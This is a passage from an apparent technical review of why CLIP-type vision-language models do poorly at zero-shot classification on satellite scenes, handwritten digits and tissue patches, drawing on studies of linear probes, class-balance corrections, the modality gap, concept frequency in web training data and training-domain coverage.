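This result is hard to explain by the probe's flexibility, because with one example per class, a classifier can do little more than judge which example a new image resembles most. If that works better than matching images to class names, images of the same land type must already lie fairly close together in CLIP's features. The flower test uses ordinary photographs, so its result shows that a model can fail to match images to words even when the kind of image is familiar.

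*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) removes text and classifies images by their similarity to a few labelled ones. SigLIP, a CLIP-type model, did better in this setting than DINO, which learns from images alone, so training on captions doesn't seem to leave the image embeddings badly organised.

*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports 74.6% accuracy on EuroSAT for a probe trained on CLIP's features with ten labelled images per class, compared with 32.9% for zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16. On ImageNet, zero-shot classification scored higher than the probe, at 60.2% to 56.8%. The zero-shot figure for EuroSAT is low, since OpenAI reported 54.1% for its ViT-B/16, but even OpenAI's figure is about 20 points below the probe's.

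Across all the datasets, better features usually go with better zero-shot results. Radford and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between zero-shot and probe accuracy, so probe accuracy statistically accounts for about two thirds of the variation in zero-shot accuracy (0.82² is 0.67). Some of this correlation must reflect the tests themselves, since a test with many similar classes is hard for both methods. On most datasets zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points below the probe's, but on EuroSAT it was 38 points below. It came within 3 points on only five datasets, all of them tests of everyday objects, animals or food on which both methods scored over 90%.

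### Classes that the model predicts too often

A class sentence can be a poor match in two ways. It may respond to the wrong features, or its similarity may be too high or too low for every image, so that the model predicts the class far too often or hardly ever. The small CLIP model that never predicted six of the ten digits is an extreme case of the second problem. An adjustable offset for each class, as in ordinary logistic regression, would correct this, but CLIP's zero-shot classifier has none.

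Shin and colleagues attribute the problem to unbalanced pretraining data, which inflates the scores of common classes. Their method, OTTER, labels a whole batch of images together so that the share of predictions in each class matches a given class balance. Among all assignments that meet this requirement, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of $-\log p_{ic}$ over the images, where $p_{ic}$ is the model's probability that image $i$ belongs to its assigned class $c$.

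The OTTER paper gives an example with two images, one from each class. The model gives the first image probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for classes 1 and 2, and the second 0.1 and 0.9. Choosing the more probable class for each image would put both in class 2. OTTER has to put one image in each class, so it compares the two possible assignments. Putting the first image in class 1 and the second in class 2 gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, while the reverse gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. OTTER chooses the assignment with the larger product, which correctly puts the first image in class 1.

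Given the true class balance, OTTER raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by almost 5 points on average over 17 image datasets. EuroSAT had one of the larger gains, from 32.9% to 42.0%, but this closed only about a fifth of the gap to the ten-image probe, which reaches 75% with a hundred labelled images in total. Shin and colleagues also prove that OTTER would produce the best possible classifier if inflated scores for common classes were the only fault and the model's probabilities were otherwise accurate. Since OTTER falls so far short of the probe, the EuroSAT sentences must have other faults, probably including weights on the wrong features.

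A user with no labels also wouldn't normally know the true class balance. When Shin and colleagues estimated it from the zero-shot predictions and ten labelled images per class, accuracy reached only 34.0% on EuroSAT and dropped from 39.0% to 31.2% on a test of textures.

Han, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning*, use a method that needs no labels. It processes images one at a time, keeps an estimate of each class's share based on the model's own predictions, and divides each new class probability by that class's share. EuroSAT accuracy rose from 41.4% to 45.6% with ViT-B/16 and from 31.6% to 40.3% with the smaller ResNet-50 version of CLIP. These were the largest gains among the 13 datasets in their comparison. EuroSAT suits the method because its classes are about equally common. If one class is actually much more common than the others,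 dividing by its share could penalise correct predictions.

Another apparent remedy is to move the images and the words closer together. CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings form two separate clusters, and researchers call the distance between them the modality gap. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, took the vector $g$ from the average text embedding to the average image embedding. They subtracted $\alpha g$ from every image embedding $x$ and added it to every class embedding $t_c$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. Before rescaling, the similarity becomes

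$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot(t_c+\alpha g) = x\cdot t_c + \alpha\, x\cdot g - \alpha\, g\cdot t_c - \alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

For a given image, the second and fourth terms are the same for every class, so they can't affect which class wins. The third term gives each class a fixed bonus or penalty on all images, whether or not the class needs one. On average over ten datasets, a small shift improved accuracy and a larger one reduced it, even though the gap kept shrinking. On EuroSAT, ranking the classes by bonus gave almost the same order as ranking them by predictions gained (rank correlation 0.976 at $\alpha = 0.5$). Accuracy depends on how the class sentences compare with one another for a given image, so bringing images and sentences closer on average doesn't necessarily improve it.

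### Models that answer in text

Multimodal language models can have the same trouble, although they match images to words differently. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* In this openly available model, a small network called the projector converts the output of CLIP's image encoder into input for a language model. CLIP on its own scored 74.8% on ImageNet. LLaVA, with the same encoder and at least 20 times as many parameters, scored 22.8% when asked an open question about each image.

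Asking LLaVA an open-ended question exaggerated its failure, because an answer counted as correct only if it contained the exact class name. Zhang and colleagues therefore also had the model assign a probability to every class name, which raised accuracy to 35.3%. Adjusting for how probable each name was without the image raised it to 47.6%, still 27 points below CLIP. The gain from this adjustment means that LLaVA too had favoured some names regardless of the image.

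Zhang and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to the last layer of LLaVA's language model, and it scored 77.1%. Most of the information about the class was therefore still present in the last layer but did not reach the answer. This probe was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labels, so it has the weakness described above, but they also tested whether the model could learn to use the information. When they trained only the projector on ImageNet's images and class names, 85.7% of LLaVA's answers were correct, about the same as for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features (85.2%).

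LLaVA seems to have failed on particular classes because it had too little training on them. Its accuracy was 82.7% on ImageNet classes whose names occurred more than 10,000 times in its multimodal training data, and 3.0% on classes with fewer than 10 occurrences. CLIP's accuracy on the same classes showed no relation to these counts, which suggests that the rare classes weren't simply harder to recognise. The link also disappeared after LLaVA was fine-tuned on ImageNet. Training on captions that merely mentioned the class name worked nearly as well as training directly on classification. On flowers, cars and a set of everyday objects, the captions brought accuracy to between 85% and 96%, which was 2 to 6 points lower than direct training.

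Later experiments found the same disconnect between a model's features and its answers. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found evidence for the correct answer in the middle layers of three models, but this evidence had little effect on the output until the final layers. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which altering the image barely affected a model's answer. Probes on the image encoders of six models could still tell the altered images from the originals with 72% to 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

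In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) checked how widespread the problem was among 15 models, all much smaller than today's leading systems. They turned ImageNet and tests of flowers, pets and food into five-option multiple-choice questions, using the wrong answers that another CLIP-type model scored as most likely. Molmo averaged 68.4%, while its CLIP image encoder alone scored 86.7%. The best model, Qwen2-VL, scored 87.9%, only 4.6 points behind its own encoder.

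Ghosh and colleagues retrained LLaVA-type models, changing one component at a time, to find out what narrows the gap. Training both the language model and the projector on captioned images, instead of only the projector, added 5.5 points on average. Replacing rough web captions with detailed human ones made little difference. All their changes combined raised accuracy from 52.8% to 73.4%, well short of Qwen2-VL. They attribute most of the remaining difference to the amount of pretraining. Qwen2-VL learned from 1.4 trillion tokens (the word fragments and image pieces that such models process), several thousand times as many as their own models.

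## Rare concepts in the training data

One popular explanation of CLIP's failures is that how often a concept, such as "night snake", appears in the pretraining data (its concept frequency) largely determines how well the model recognises it. If this is right, CLIP does badly on satellite scenes, digits and tumours because the web has too few captioned examples of them, and a big enough dataset would fix all three failures.

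CLIP's text encoder learns what "night snake" means mainly from captions that contain those words, while its image encoder learns about scales and body shapes from every picture of a reptile. A rare name could therefore get a poor sentence embedding even if the image features separate the animals well. That would fit the large losses when CLIP matches satellite images and digits to words.

### Counting concepts in captioned images

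Web data come without labels, so researchers can only estimate how often a concept occurs. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* took 4,029 concepts from 27 downstream tasks: 17 classification tests, two tests of matching images to captions, and eight sets of prompts for image generators. For the classification tests, the concepts were the class names, such as "tench" or "pasture land". For the others, they were the nouns in the captions and prompts. The count then took four steps:

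1. Software picked out the nouns in every caption, reduced them to their base form ("snakes" to "snake"), and built an index from each word to the captions containing it.
2. For a concept of several words, it looked up each word separately and kept the captions that contained all of them. A caption about a snake seen at night would therefore count towards "night snake".
3. RAM++, a model that tags images, estimated the probability that each concept was present in each image. It worked from short descriptions of the concepts written by GPT-4, and only probabilities above 0.7 counted.
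4. The frequency of a concept was the number of pairs in which both the caption and the image passed.

The last step matters because captions often don't match their images. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the two shared no listed concept.

Udandarao and colleagues counted how often concepts appear in four public datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs, then compared the counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP-type models that other groups had trained on those datasets. OpenAI has not released its training data, but concept frequencies in the four public datasets correlate with one another at between 0.63 and 0.97, so a concept that is rare in one web collection is probably rare in OpenAI's too.

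### The log-linear trend

Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

$$A = a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

In the formula $A = a + b \log_{10} f$, $A$ is accuracy on a concept, $f$ is the concept's frequency, $a$ is the accuracy when $f$ is 1, and $b$ is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in frequency. Suppose that $a$ is 20 and $b$ is 10 (both invented). A concept with 100 examples then gets 20 + 10 × 2 = 40%, one with 1,000 gets 50%, and one with 10,000 gets 60%. Going from 40% to 50% takes 900 extra examples, while going from 60% to 70% takes 90,000. This is why the paper's title calls the need for data exponential.

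The paper also reports average accuracy for concepts in each frequency range. The table shows four of the ten models. CC-3M, CC-12M and YFCC-15M are the smaller datasets, with roughly 3, 12 and 15 million pairs, and LAION-400M is about the size of OpenAI's dataset.

| Model and dataset | Not found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CC-3M | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
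| ViT-B/16, CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B/16, YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

From the second column of scores to the last, the CC-3M model gains about 10 points for each tenfold increase in examples, and the LAION-400M model gains about 6. At the LAION-400M model's rate, a gain of 10 points takes almost 50 times as many examples.

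The "not found" column is harder to reconcile with the paper's title. The LAION-400M model gets 60.4% on concepts that the count did not find even once, so an estimated frequency of zero does not guarantee that a model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs will fail. The count may have missed many examples. Udandarao and colleagues warn that it is noisy, which is why they left these concepts out of their main plots. Or the model may be able to recognise some things it has hardly seen, perhaps by combining what it learned about the words in the name.

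The trend appeared whether the prompts used bare class names, one template or 80, and whether the count used captions alone, images alone or both. It also appeared with two modified training methods. In some plots, accuracy dipped for concepts with more than 10,000 examples. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that many of these concepts have ambiguous names ("watch", "bear", "fly") or are very broad ("dog" in a test that also has dog breeds).

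A class's frequency also correlates less with its accuracy in CLIP than in an ordinary classifier trained on class labels, and CLIP's correlation weakens further as the training data grows, according to *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). Wen and colleagues traced part of this difference to the training batches. An ordinary classifier compares every image with all the classes at once, so common classes constantly push down the scores of rare ones. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in its batch, which leave out most classes. When Wen and colleagues made an ordinary classifier choose among a random subset of classes at each step, its bias towards common classes dropped to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple template captions.

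### Whether frequency is the cause

Frequency and accuracy could be correlated because a dataset with many pictures of a concept is also more likely to contain near-copies of the test images, which the model might be recognising. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took 200 million LAION pairs, removed the 50 million whose images most resembled test images (a method from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023)), and analysed a model trained on the rest. Accuracy fell a lot, but the log-linear trend remained. The removal was based on similarity to ImageNet's images, so the check is weaker for tests that look nothing like ImageNet.

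A second check used SynthCI-30M, a dataset of 30 million artificial images and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts. A model trained on it showed the same trend, so the trend isn't caused by the way web pages are written.

Neither check rules out that rare concepts are harder in themselves. Many are species or aircraft variants that differ from their neighbours in small details, and people would confuse them too. Better evidence comes from giving the same test to models trained on different data. OpenAI trained two small CLIP models, one on Flickr photographs (from a collection called YFCC) and one on its own data. The Flickr model did better on flowers and also on 500 bird species, where it scored 19.9% against 4.5% for the other. It did worse at identifying car models, scoring 3.8% against 10.9%. Averaged over all the tests, the two were nearly equal (29.6% and 30.0%).

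Both models were tested on the same bird images, so the difference in accuracy must come from the training data. OpenAI suspects that the Flickr photographs include more birds and that its own collection includes more cars, but it did not count either.

*HiCLIP* (2023) counted car and aircraft names in a 15-million-pair subset of the same Flickr collection. None of the captions contained a class name from the car test, such as "Audi V8 Sedan 1994", and 0.04% contained one from the aircraft test. A CLIP model trained on this subset scored 2.6% on cars and 1.2% on aircraft. The car result fits the frequency hypothesis, although the count would miss a photograph captioned "my old Audi". The aircraft result fits less well, because 0.04% is about 6,000 captions, or 60 for each of the 100 classes, and models trained on YFCC-15M averaged 24% to 30% on concepts in that frequency range. The aircraft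 score is barely above chance, so something besides rarity must make these classes hard, probably how alike the aircraft look.

### Night snakes and other rare classes

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, counted concepts differently, using only captions but allowing for synonyms. They had ChatGPT list synonyms for each class, then ran a text search for every LAION caption that contained one. Next, they used a second language model, Llama 2, to discard captions in which the word meant something else, such as "tiger shark" or "Tiger Woods" for the class "tiger". They adjusted the class definitions they gave Llama 2 until at least 85% of the captions it kept in a small hand-checked sample were correct.

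CLIP's accuracy is below 10% on more than ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including the night snake. Parashar and colleagues also compared the rarest fifth of classes in each of nine tests with the rest, using a ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M. Accuracy averaged 52.5% on the rarest classes and 65.7% on the others. The difference was 29 points for bird species but only 4 for pets, and for types of food the model did slightly better on the rare classes than on the common ones. Frequency is therefore a useful guide to accuracy on average, but not on every test. The relationship did not hold on a test of textures, which Parashar and colleagues attribute to overlapping classes such as "dotted" and "polka dotted".

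OpenAI's cap of 20,000 pairs per search term should have reduced this imbalance, but it couldn't add pictures of rare concepts. Parashar and colleagues examined published statistics from MetaCLIP, a reconstruction of OpenAI's method with the same cap, and found that the average term had about 1,200 pairs and more than half of the terms had fewer than 50.

Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from their list of rare concepts. It has 130,000 images of 290 concepts, including the wormsnake, eggnog and the letter opener. Half of the concepts had fewer than 100 examples in LAION-400M. The researchers collected images posted after January 2023, to reduce overlap with the training data, and checked the labels by hand. They tested 40 models. The table compares a small and a large model from each of three datasets.

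| Dataset | Model | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data | ViT-B/32 | 63.3% | 33.5% | 29.8 |
| OpenAI's data | ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 45.3% | 30.2 |
| DataComp | ViT-B/32 | 69.2% | 46.9% | 22.3 |
| DataComp | ViT-L/14 | 79.2% | 63.0% | 16.2 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-B/32 | 66.6% | 41.8% | 24.8 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG/14 | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 |

The paper's text reports a drop of up to 20 points, but its full results include several larger drops, up to 37 points. The drop is more striking because "Let It Wag!" has fewer than a third as many classes to choose from. However, it includes many similar birds, snakes and aircraft, and the paper doesn't compare them with common concepts that are equally hard to tell apart, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

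Larger models seem to be closing the gap between rare and common concepts. Among the high-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet went with 1.58 extra points on "Let It Wag!". The best model, a large one trained on data selected by Apple's filtering method, scored 71.9% on "Let It Wag!", only 11.5 points below its ImageNet score. The gap narrows partly because a model near the top of ImageNet has little left to gain there. Going from the small to the large LAION-2B model removed 40% of the errors on ImageNet and 37% of those on "Let It Wag!", so by this measure larger models are improving on rare concepts at about the same rate as on common ones. OpenAI's two models show no narrowing of the gap.

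### More data and new combinations

A tenfold larger dataset should help most where examples are scarce. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion different image-text pairs. Each model processed 100 billion examples in total, so the smallest dataset was repeated about a hundred times. As the dataset grew, the largest model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet went from 70.4% to 74.4% to 75.1%. On a test of locating household photographs from around the world, with ten labelled examples per place, its scores were 35.4%, 40.9% and 46.3%. The last tenfold increase added 0.7 points for ImageNet's mostly familiar objects and 5.4 for the household scenes. Since the total amount of training was the same, the gain came from variety, which a count of how often a concept appears in training would not capture.

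Counts of single concepts also ignore combinations. A model that has learned "horse" and "umbrella" separately might or might not recognise a horse under an umbrella. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, used the counting method described above to find test images and captions whose objects never occurred together in the pretraining data, although each had occurred separately. When searching for the image that fits a caption, CLIP-type models did almost as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. The geometric mean of the objects' frequencies predicted success:

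$$f_{\text{avg}} = (f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n)^{1/n}$$

For two objects that occur 100 and 1,000,000 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, whereas the ordinary mean is about 500,000. One rare object therefore lowers the prediction sharply, and adding more pictures of the common one raises it only slightly.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reached a less optimistic result. It used generated images that each combine an ImageNet object with an accessory, and measured how much more often the two words occur together in captions than chance would predict:

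$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The correlation between this measure and CLIP's accuracy was 0.99, with an accuracy gap of 18% between unusual and usual combinations. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Wiedemer and colleagues mainly counted a search as successful if the right answer was among the top ten, which is easier than picking the single best class. They also used real photographs, in which even new combinations tend to be ordinary. An odd pairing probably lowers accuracy somewhat, but much less than never having seen the object.

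Both studies are about objects. Wiedemer and colleagues note that their method can't reliably count styles or other abstract properties, so their result doesn't show whether a model that recognises forests in photos taken from the ground will also recognise them in satellite images.

### Digits, satellite scenes and tissue

The hypothesis is easiest to check on digits, and the evidence there counts against it. Al-Tahan and colleagues searched LAION-400M's captions and found between 100,000 and 1.8 million for each digit written as a word, and between 1.2 and 6 million for each numeral. (The paper's appendix gives higher counts for numerals, 15 to 48 million.) Models trained on that dataset average 65% to 77% accuracy on concepts with 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Digits have at least ten times as many captions and only ten classes to choose from, so these models should be close to perfect on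 them, but they are not.

These are counts of captions, though, and a caption containing "7" may describe a 7-inch tablet or a photograph taken on 7 May. The stricter method, which also checks the image, has not been applied here because MNIST was not among the 17 classification tests. But even if only one caption in a hundred accompanied a picture of the digit, each digit would still have at least 12,000 such pictures from the numerals alone. A shortage of digits in general can't explain the result, although handwritten digits may be much scarcer than printed ones.

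EuroSAT was one of the 17 tests, but its ten land-use classes hardly affect the published trend, which averages over thousands of concepts from all the tests. In separate figures from Parashar and colleagues, the LAION-400M model scored 23.9% on the rarest fifth of EuroSAT's classes (about two of the ten) and 65.0% on the rest. This 41-point difference was the largest in any of their nine tests, and on its own, it looks like strong support for the frequency hypothesis.

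Two other results from the same paper weaken this explanation. Replacing the class names with more common synonyms raised the score on the rare classes from 23.9% to 41.9% without any retraining, so the model had learned more about these land types than its score with the official names showed. A model of the same size trained on LAION-2B, which has five times as many pairs, scored 38.1% on the rare classes but 54.0% on the common ones, 11 points lower than the first model. Extra data should not make the common classes worse. EuroSAT scores vary a lot between similar models, so the drop may be partly chance, but that variation also makes the 41-point difference between common and rare classes less convincing.

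LAION lacks satellite pictures of these classes. Parashar and colleagues tried to improve the model by collecting up to 500 captioned images per class from LAION-400M and training a linear classifier on them. The model had already seen all of these images, so the method added no data and only gave rare classes as much weight as common ones. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 73.1% on birds and from 16.7% to 33.1% on aircraft, but fell from 51.5% to 15.6% on EuroSAT. The search had found at most one satellite image each for "annual crop" and "herbaceous vegetation". Fields and vegetation are often photographed from the ground, so counting the words alone would not show how few of the pictures were taken from above.

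None of these studies includes a count for tissue patches. PatchCamelyon is not among the 17 tests used by Udandarao and colleagues or the nine used by Parashar and colleagues. It is reasonable to guess that such patches are rare in the training data, since people seldom post images of stained lymph nodes online. Rarity could also explain why CLIP's image features lose more on this test than on satellite scenes or digits. The guess would be difficult to check because the four-step method relies on a tagging model to decide what each image shows. A general-purpose tagger would have to tell tumour from healthy tissue, the task that CLIP-type models fail.

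## Kinds of image absent from the training data

A concept can be common on the web without appearing there in the form a test uses. Web photographs often show the number 7, on price tags, football shirts and front doors, but few show a small white handwritten 7 on a black square. It therefore helps to distinguish the concept (what an image shows) from the image domain (how it was made and how it looks).

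| | Familiar kind of image | Unfamiliar kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| Common concept | Photograph of a dog | MNIST seven (unusual look), EuroSAT river (unusual view) |
| Rare concept | Photograph of a night snake | Tissue patch containing tumour |

The word "tumour" is common, but few web pages show a tumour under a microscope. The rarity of the concept could explain CLIP's errors on the night snake, but not its errors on digits or rivers, which are common concepts.

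Let $n(c,d)$ be the number of training images that show concept $c$ in domain $d$. The counts behind the log-linear frequency trend estimate only the total over all domains:

$$n(c)=\sum_d n(c,d)$$

A training set could contain a million pictures of rivers, all taken from the riverbank. The number of river images, $n(\text{river})$, would be a million, but the number of satellite images of rivers, $n(\text{river},\text{satellite})$, would be zero. Whether the model recognises a river in a satellite image would then depend on how much of what it learned from ground-level pictures carries over.

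### The search for MNIST-like images

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that OpenAI searched CLIP's pretraining data for near-duplicates of MNIST's handwritten digits and for images with similar content. The two searches found almost no images that resemble MNIST's, even though millions of web captions mention digits. Digitally rendered text, which CLIP reads well, is common in the same data.

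Radford and colleagues conclude from this that CLIP does little to solve the old problem that neural networks generalise poorly to unfamiliar data. Instead, it relies on a training set so large and varied that, with luck, every test image will be "effectively in-distribution", meaning similar to something in the training data. They call this a "naive assumption" and say that MNIST shows how easily it fails.

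The search shows that such images were missing, but not that their absence caused the errors. A linear probe on CLIP's features classifies MNIST almost perfectly, so the image encoder can separate the digits despite their unfamiliar look. If the missing images contributed to the errors, it is probably because CLIP never learned to match digits that look like this to the words for them.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, reports a search of the pretraining data for copies of test images from 35 datasets. Nine datasets had no detectable overlap, including MNIST, a traffic sign dataset and a set of computer-generated scenes used for counting. The median overlap was 2.2%. Copies rarely changed a dataset's overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest estimated gain was 0.6 points, on a bird species dataset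 with 12.1% overlap. CLIP's good scores therefore don't come from memorising the tests, although its training data could include many images that resemble the test images without being copies.

### Satellite and tissue images in web data

Nobody outside OpenAI can search CLIP's training data, but researchers have searched LAION-5B, a public collection of more than 5 billion image–text pairs. In *From LAION-5B to LAION-EO*, Czerkawski and Francis (2023) started with 3,456 nearly cloudless images from Sentinel-2, the satellite mission that also supplied EuroSAT. They used CLIP embeddings to find the 100 most similar web images for each one, then discarded results that were too unlike the starting image or the phrase "a satellite image", which left 24,933 images. When they took the 1,000 most similar images instead of 100, 112,985 remained.

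The limit on neighbours clearly lowered the count, and Czerkawski and Francis think LAION-5B probably contains more satellite images than the search found. The search also required images to be at least 256 pixels wide and high, while EuroSAT's are 64 pixels across, so some of the satellite images it found may look quite different from EuroSAT's.

*Quilt-1M* (2023), a dataset of microscope images of tissue paired with text, includes 22,682 pairs from LAION-5B. These cover histopathology in general, so only some can show lymph nodes, and fewer still will have captions that distinguish tumour from healthy tissue.

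At these rates, a collection of 400 million pairs would contain fewer than 10,000 of the satellite images and fewer than 2,000 of the tissue images. Both figures are rough, since the searches missed some images and OpenAI collected its data differently. They suggest that satellite and tissue images are scarce in web data but not absent, which distinguishes them from MNIST images.

### Removing the closest matches

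The most direct way to test whether a kind of image matters is to remove it from the training data and retrain the model. Two studies by overlapping teams did this with drawings, and their results seem to conflict.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) mainly used ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of about 50,000 drawings of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Models trained on ImageNet's photographs do badly on it, while CLIP does fairly well, possibly because the web is full of similar drawings. The study found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test drawings in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A LAION-trained model correctly classified up to 69% of the drawings with near-duplicates, but only 35% of those with no close match.

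That difference could arise because unusual drawings are hard anyway, so the researchers removed the close matches and retrained. They measured the similarity $s$ of two images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. For each test drawing $t$, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every web image $x$ that was closer still:

$$s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

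For example, if the ImageNet training image closest to a test drawing had a similarity of 0.6 to it, a web drawing at 0.9 had to be removed, but one at 0.55 could stay. After this filtering, no web image was closer to a test drawing than the closest ImageNet training image was.

Removing 8.3 million close matches from about 200 million pairs lowered accuracy on the drawings from 50.2% to 44.8%. The study estimates that an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs, would get about 14%. The close matches therefore explained a small part of CLIP's advantage. The result was similar for ImageNet-R, a test with paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of 200 classes, where removing 5.7 million close matches lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

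In a cruder version of the experiment, reported in the study's appendix, the researchers removed between 50 and 150 million images, starting with either the most or the least similar to an ImageNet test. Removing the most similar images predictably hurt accuracy on ImageNet-type tests, but in several cases it raised accuracy on MNIST and the house numbers of SVHN. Recognising everyday objects and reading digits evidently benefit from different training images, so a developer who filters data to improve ImageNet scores might discard images that help a model read digits.

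### Removing every drawing

The 2023 study left many drawings in the training data, removing only those that were too close to a test image. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove them all. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A natural image keeps the fine texture of the thing it shows, and a rendition, such as a sketch, painting or cartoon, simplifies or flattens it. They trained classifiers on most of these labels, ran them on about 200 million web images, and kept only the images classified with high confidence. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

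The researchers then trained small CLIP models (ViT-B/32) on different mixtures of the same total size. They also cleaned the test sets, because some drawing tests contained photographs and vice versa. The table gives average accuracy on five photograph tests and seven rendition tests.

| Training data (57 million pairs) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
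| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions, such as drawings, were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million image-text pairs, so adding more photographs did not reduce it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to drawings comes from training on drawings.

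The photographs-only model still scored far above chance, so some knowledge carries over. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

The researchers did not control which objects appeared in each dataset. Some objects are more common in drawings than in photographs, so removing the drawings would also make those objects rarer. Part of the loss may therefore be due to those objects being rarer rather than to the absence of drawings.

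### How both results can be true

The 2024 study also ran its classifiers on the earlier study's pruned datasets, and the results largely resolve the conflict. Pruning for ImageNet-R had removed 2.4 million clear renditions, only about 15% of the total, and left 13.3 million. The dataset pruned for all six tests at once still contained around 11 million.

The random web sample in the table above reached 39.6% on renditions, although the classifiers estimated that only 8% to 14% of its images, or about 5 to 8 million, were renditions. Raising the number of renditions to 16 million added just 2.5 points. A model needs some coverage of a domain, but once it has that, it can do without most of the near-copies of the test images.

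A smaller experiment in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* controlled the classes as well as the domains. The researchers trained CLIP models on photographs of every class, varied which other images they added, and tested all the models on sketches of the same held-out classes.

| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy on the held-out sketches |
|---|---|
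| None | 19.5% |
| Clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects that aren't in the test | 36.9% |
| The same styles, plus sketches that include the held-out classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles helped, even though none were sketches. Adding sketches of unrelated objects helped further and brought the model about 70% of the way from the lowest score to the highest. CLIP can therefore partly combine an object learned from photographs with a style learned from other objects. This may be how the model in the 2023 study still worked without the closest matches, as the researchers suggest.

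However, when the added sketches showed some of the other classes on the test's list of options, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches. The researchers suspect that the model learned the shortcut of assigning any sketch to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. Similarly, training on a few satellite pictures of forests might make a model too likely to label any satellite picture a forest, though nobody has tested this.

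The model almost completely failed to apply what it knew about a class from photographs to Quickdraw, a collection of rough doodles made of a few lines. A model trained on doodles of some classes recognised new doodles of those classes 50.7% of the time, but doodles of other classes only 1.7% of the time. Captions that never mentioned the style brought the final embeddings of doodles closer to those of other images, but accuracy on doodles of the other classes was still only 0.7%. Inside the network, doodles activated a more separate set of neurons than other styles did, so what the model had learned from photographs was of little use.

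Of all the domains in these experiments, doodles look the most like MNIST digits, with thin strokes, no texture and no background. The comparison is limited because OpenAI's larger models get well over 80% on MNIST. Those models trained on far more images than the models in this experiment, which used from about half a million to 10 million, and seeing printed digits may have helped them recognize handwritten ones.

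### Unfamiliar images that models handle well

An unfamiliar appearance doesn't always cause failure. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to distort photographs in ways too strange to occur even in web data. For example, they rebuilt photographs as mosaics of other small pictures, broke them into bent vertical lines, and covered them with stickers or geometric shapes. They tested 58 models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds before choosing one of 16 classes such as "dog" or "boat".

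Many models struggled to recognise distorted ImageNet images, but the best ones matched or beat the best human participants. This counts against the idea that a model can only recognise kinds of image it has trained on. It is weaker evidence about zero-shot classification, because the web-trained models tested had also trained on ImageNet's labels. A dog seen through a mosaic also keeps its outline and rough colours, whereas a satellite image of a river may share very little with a photograph taken from its bank.

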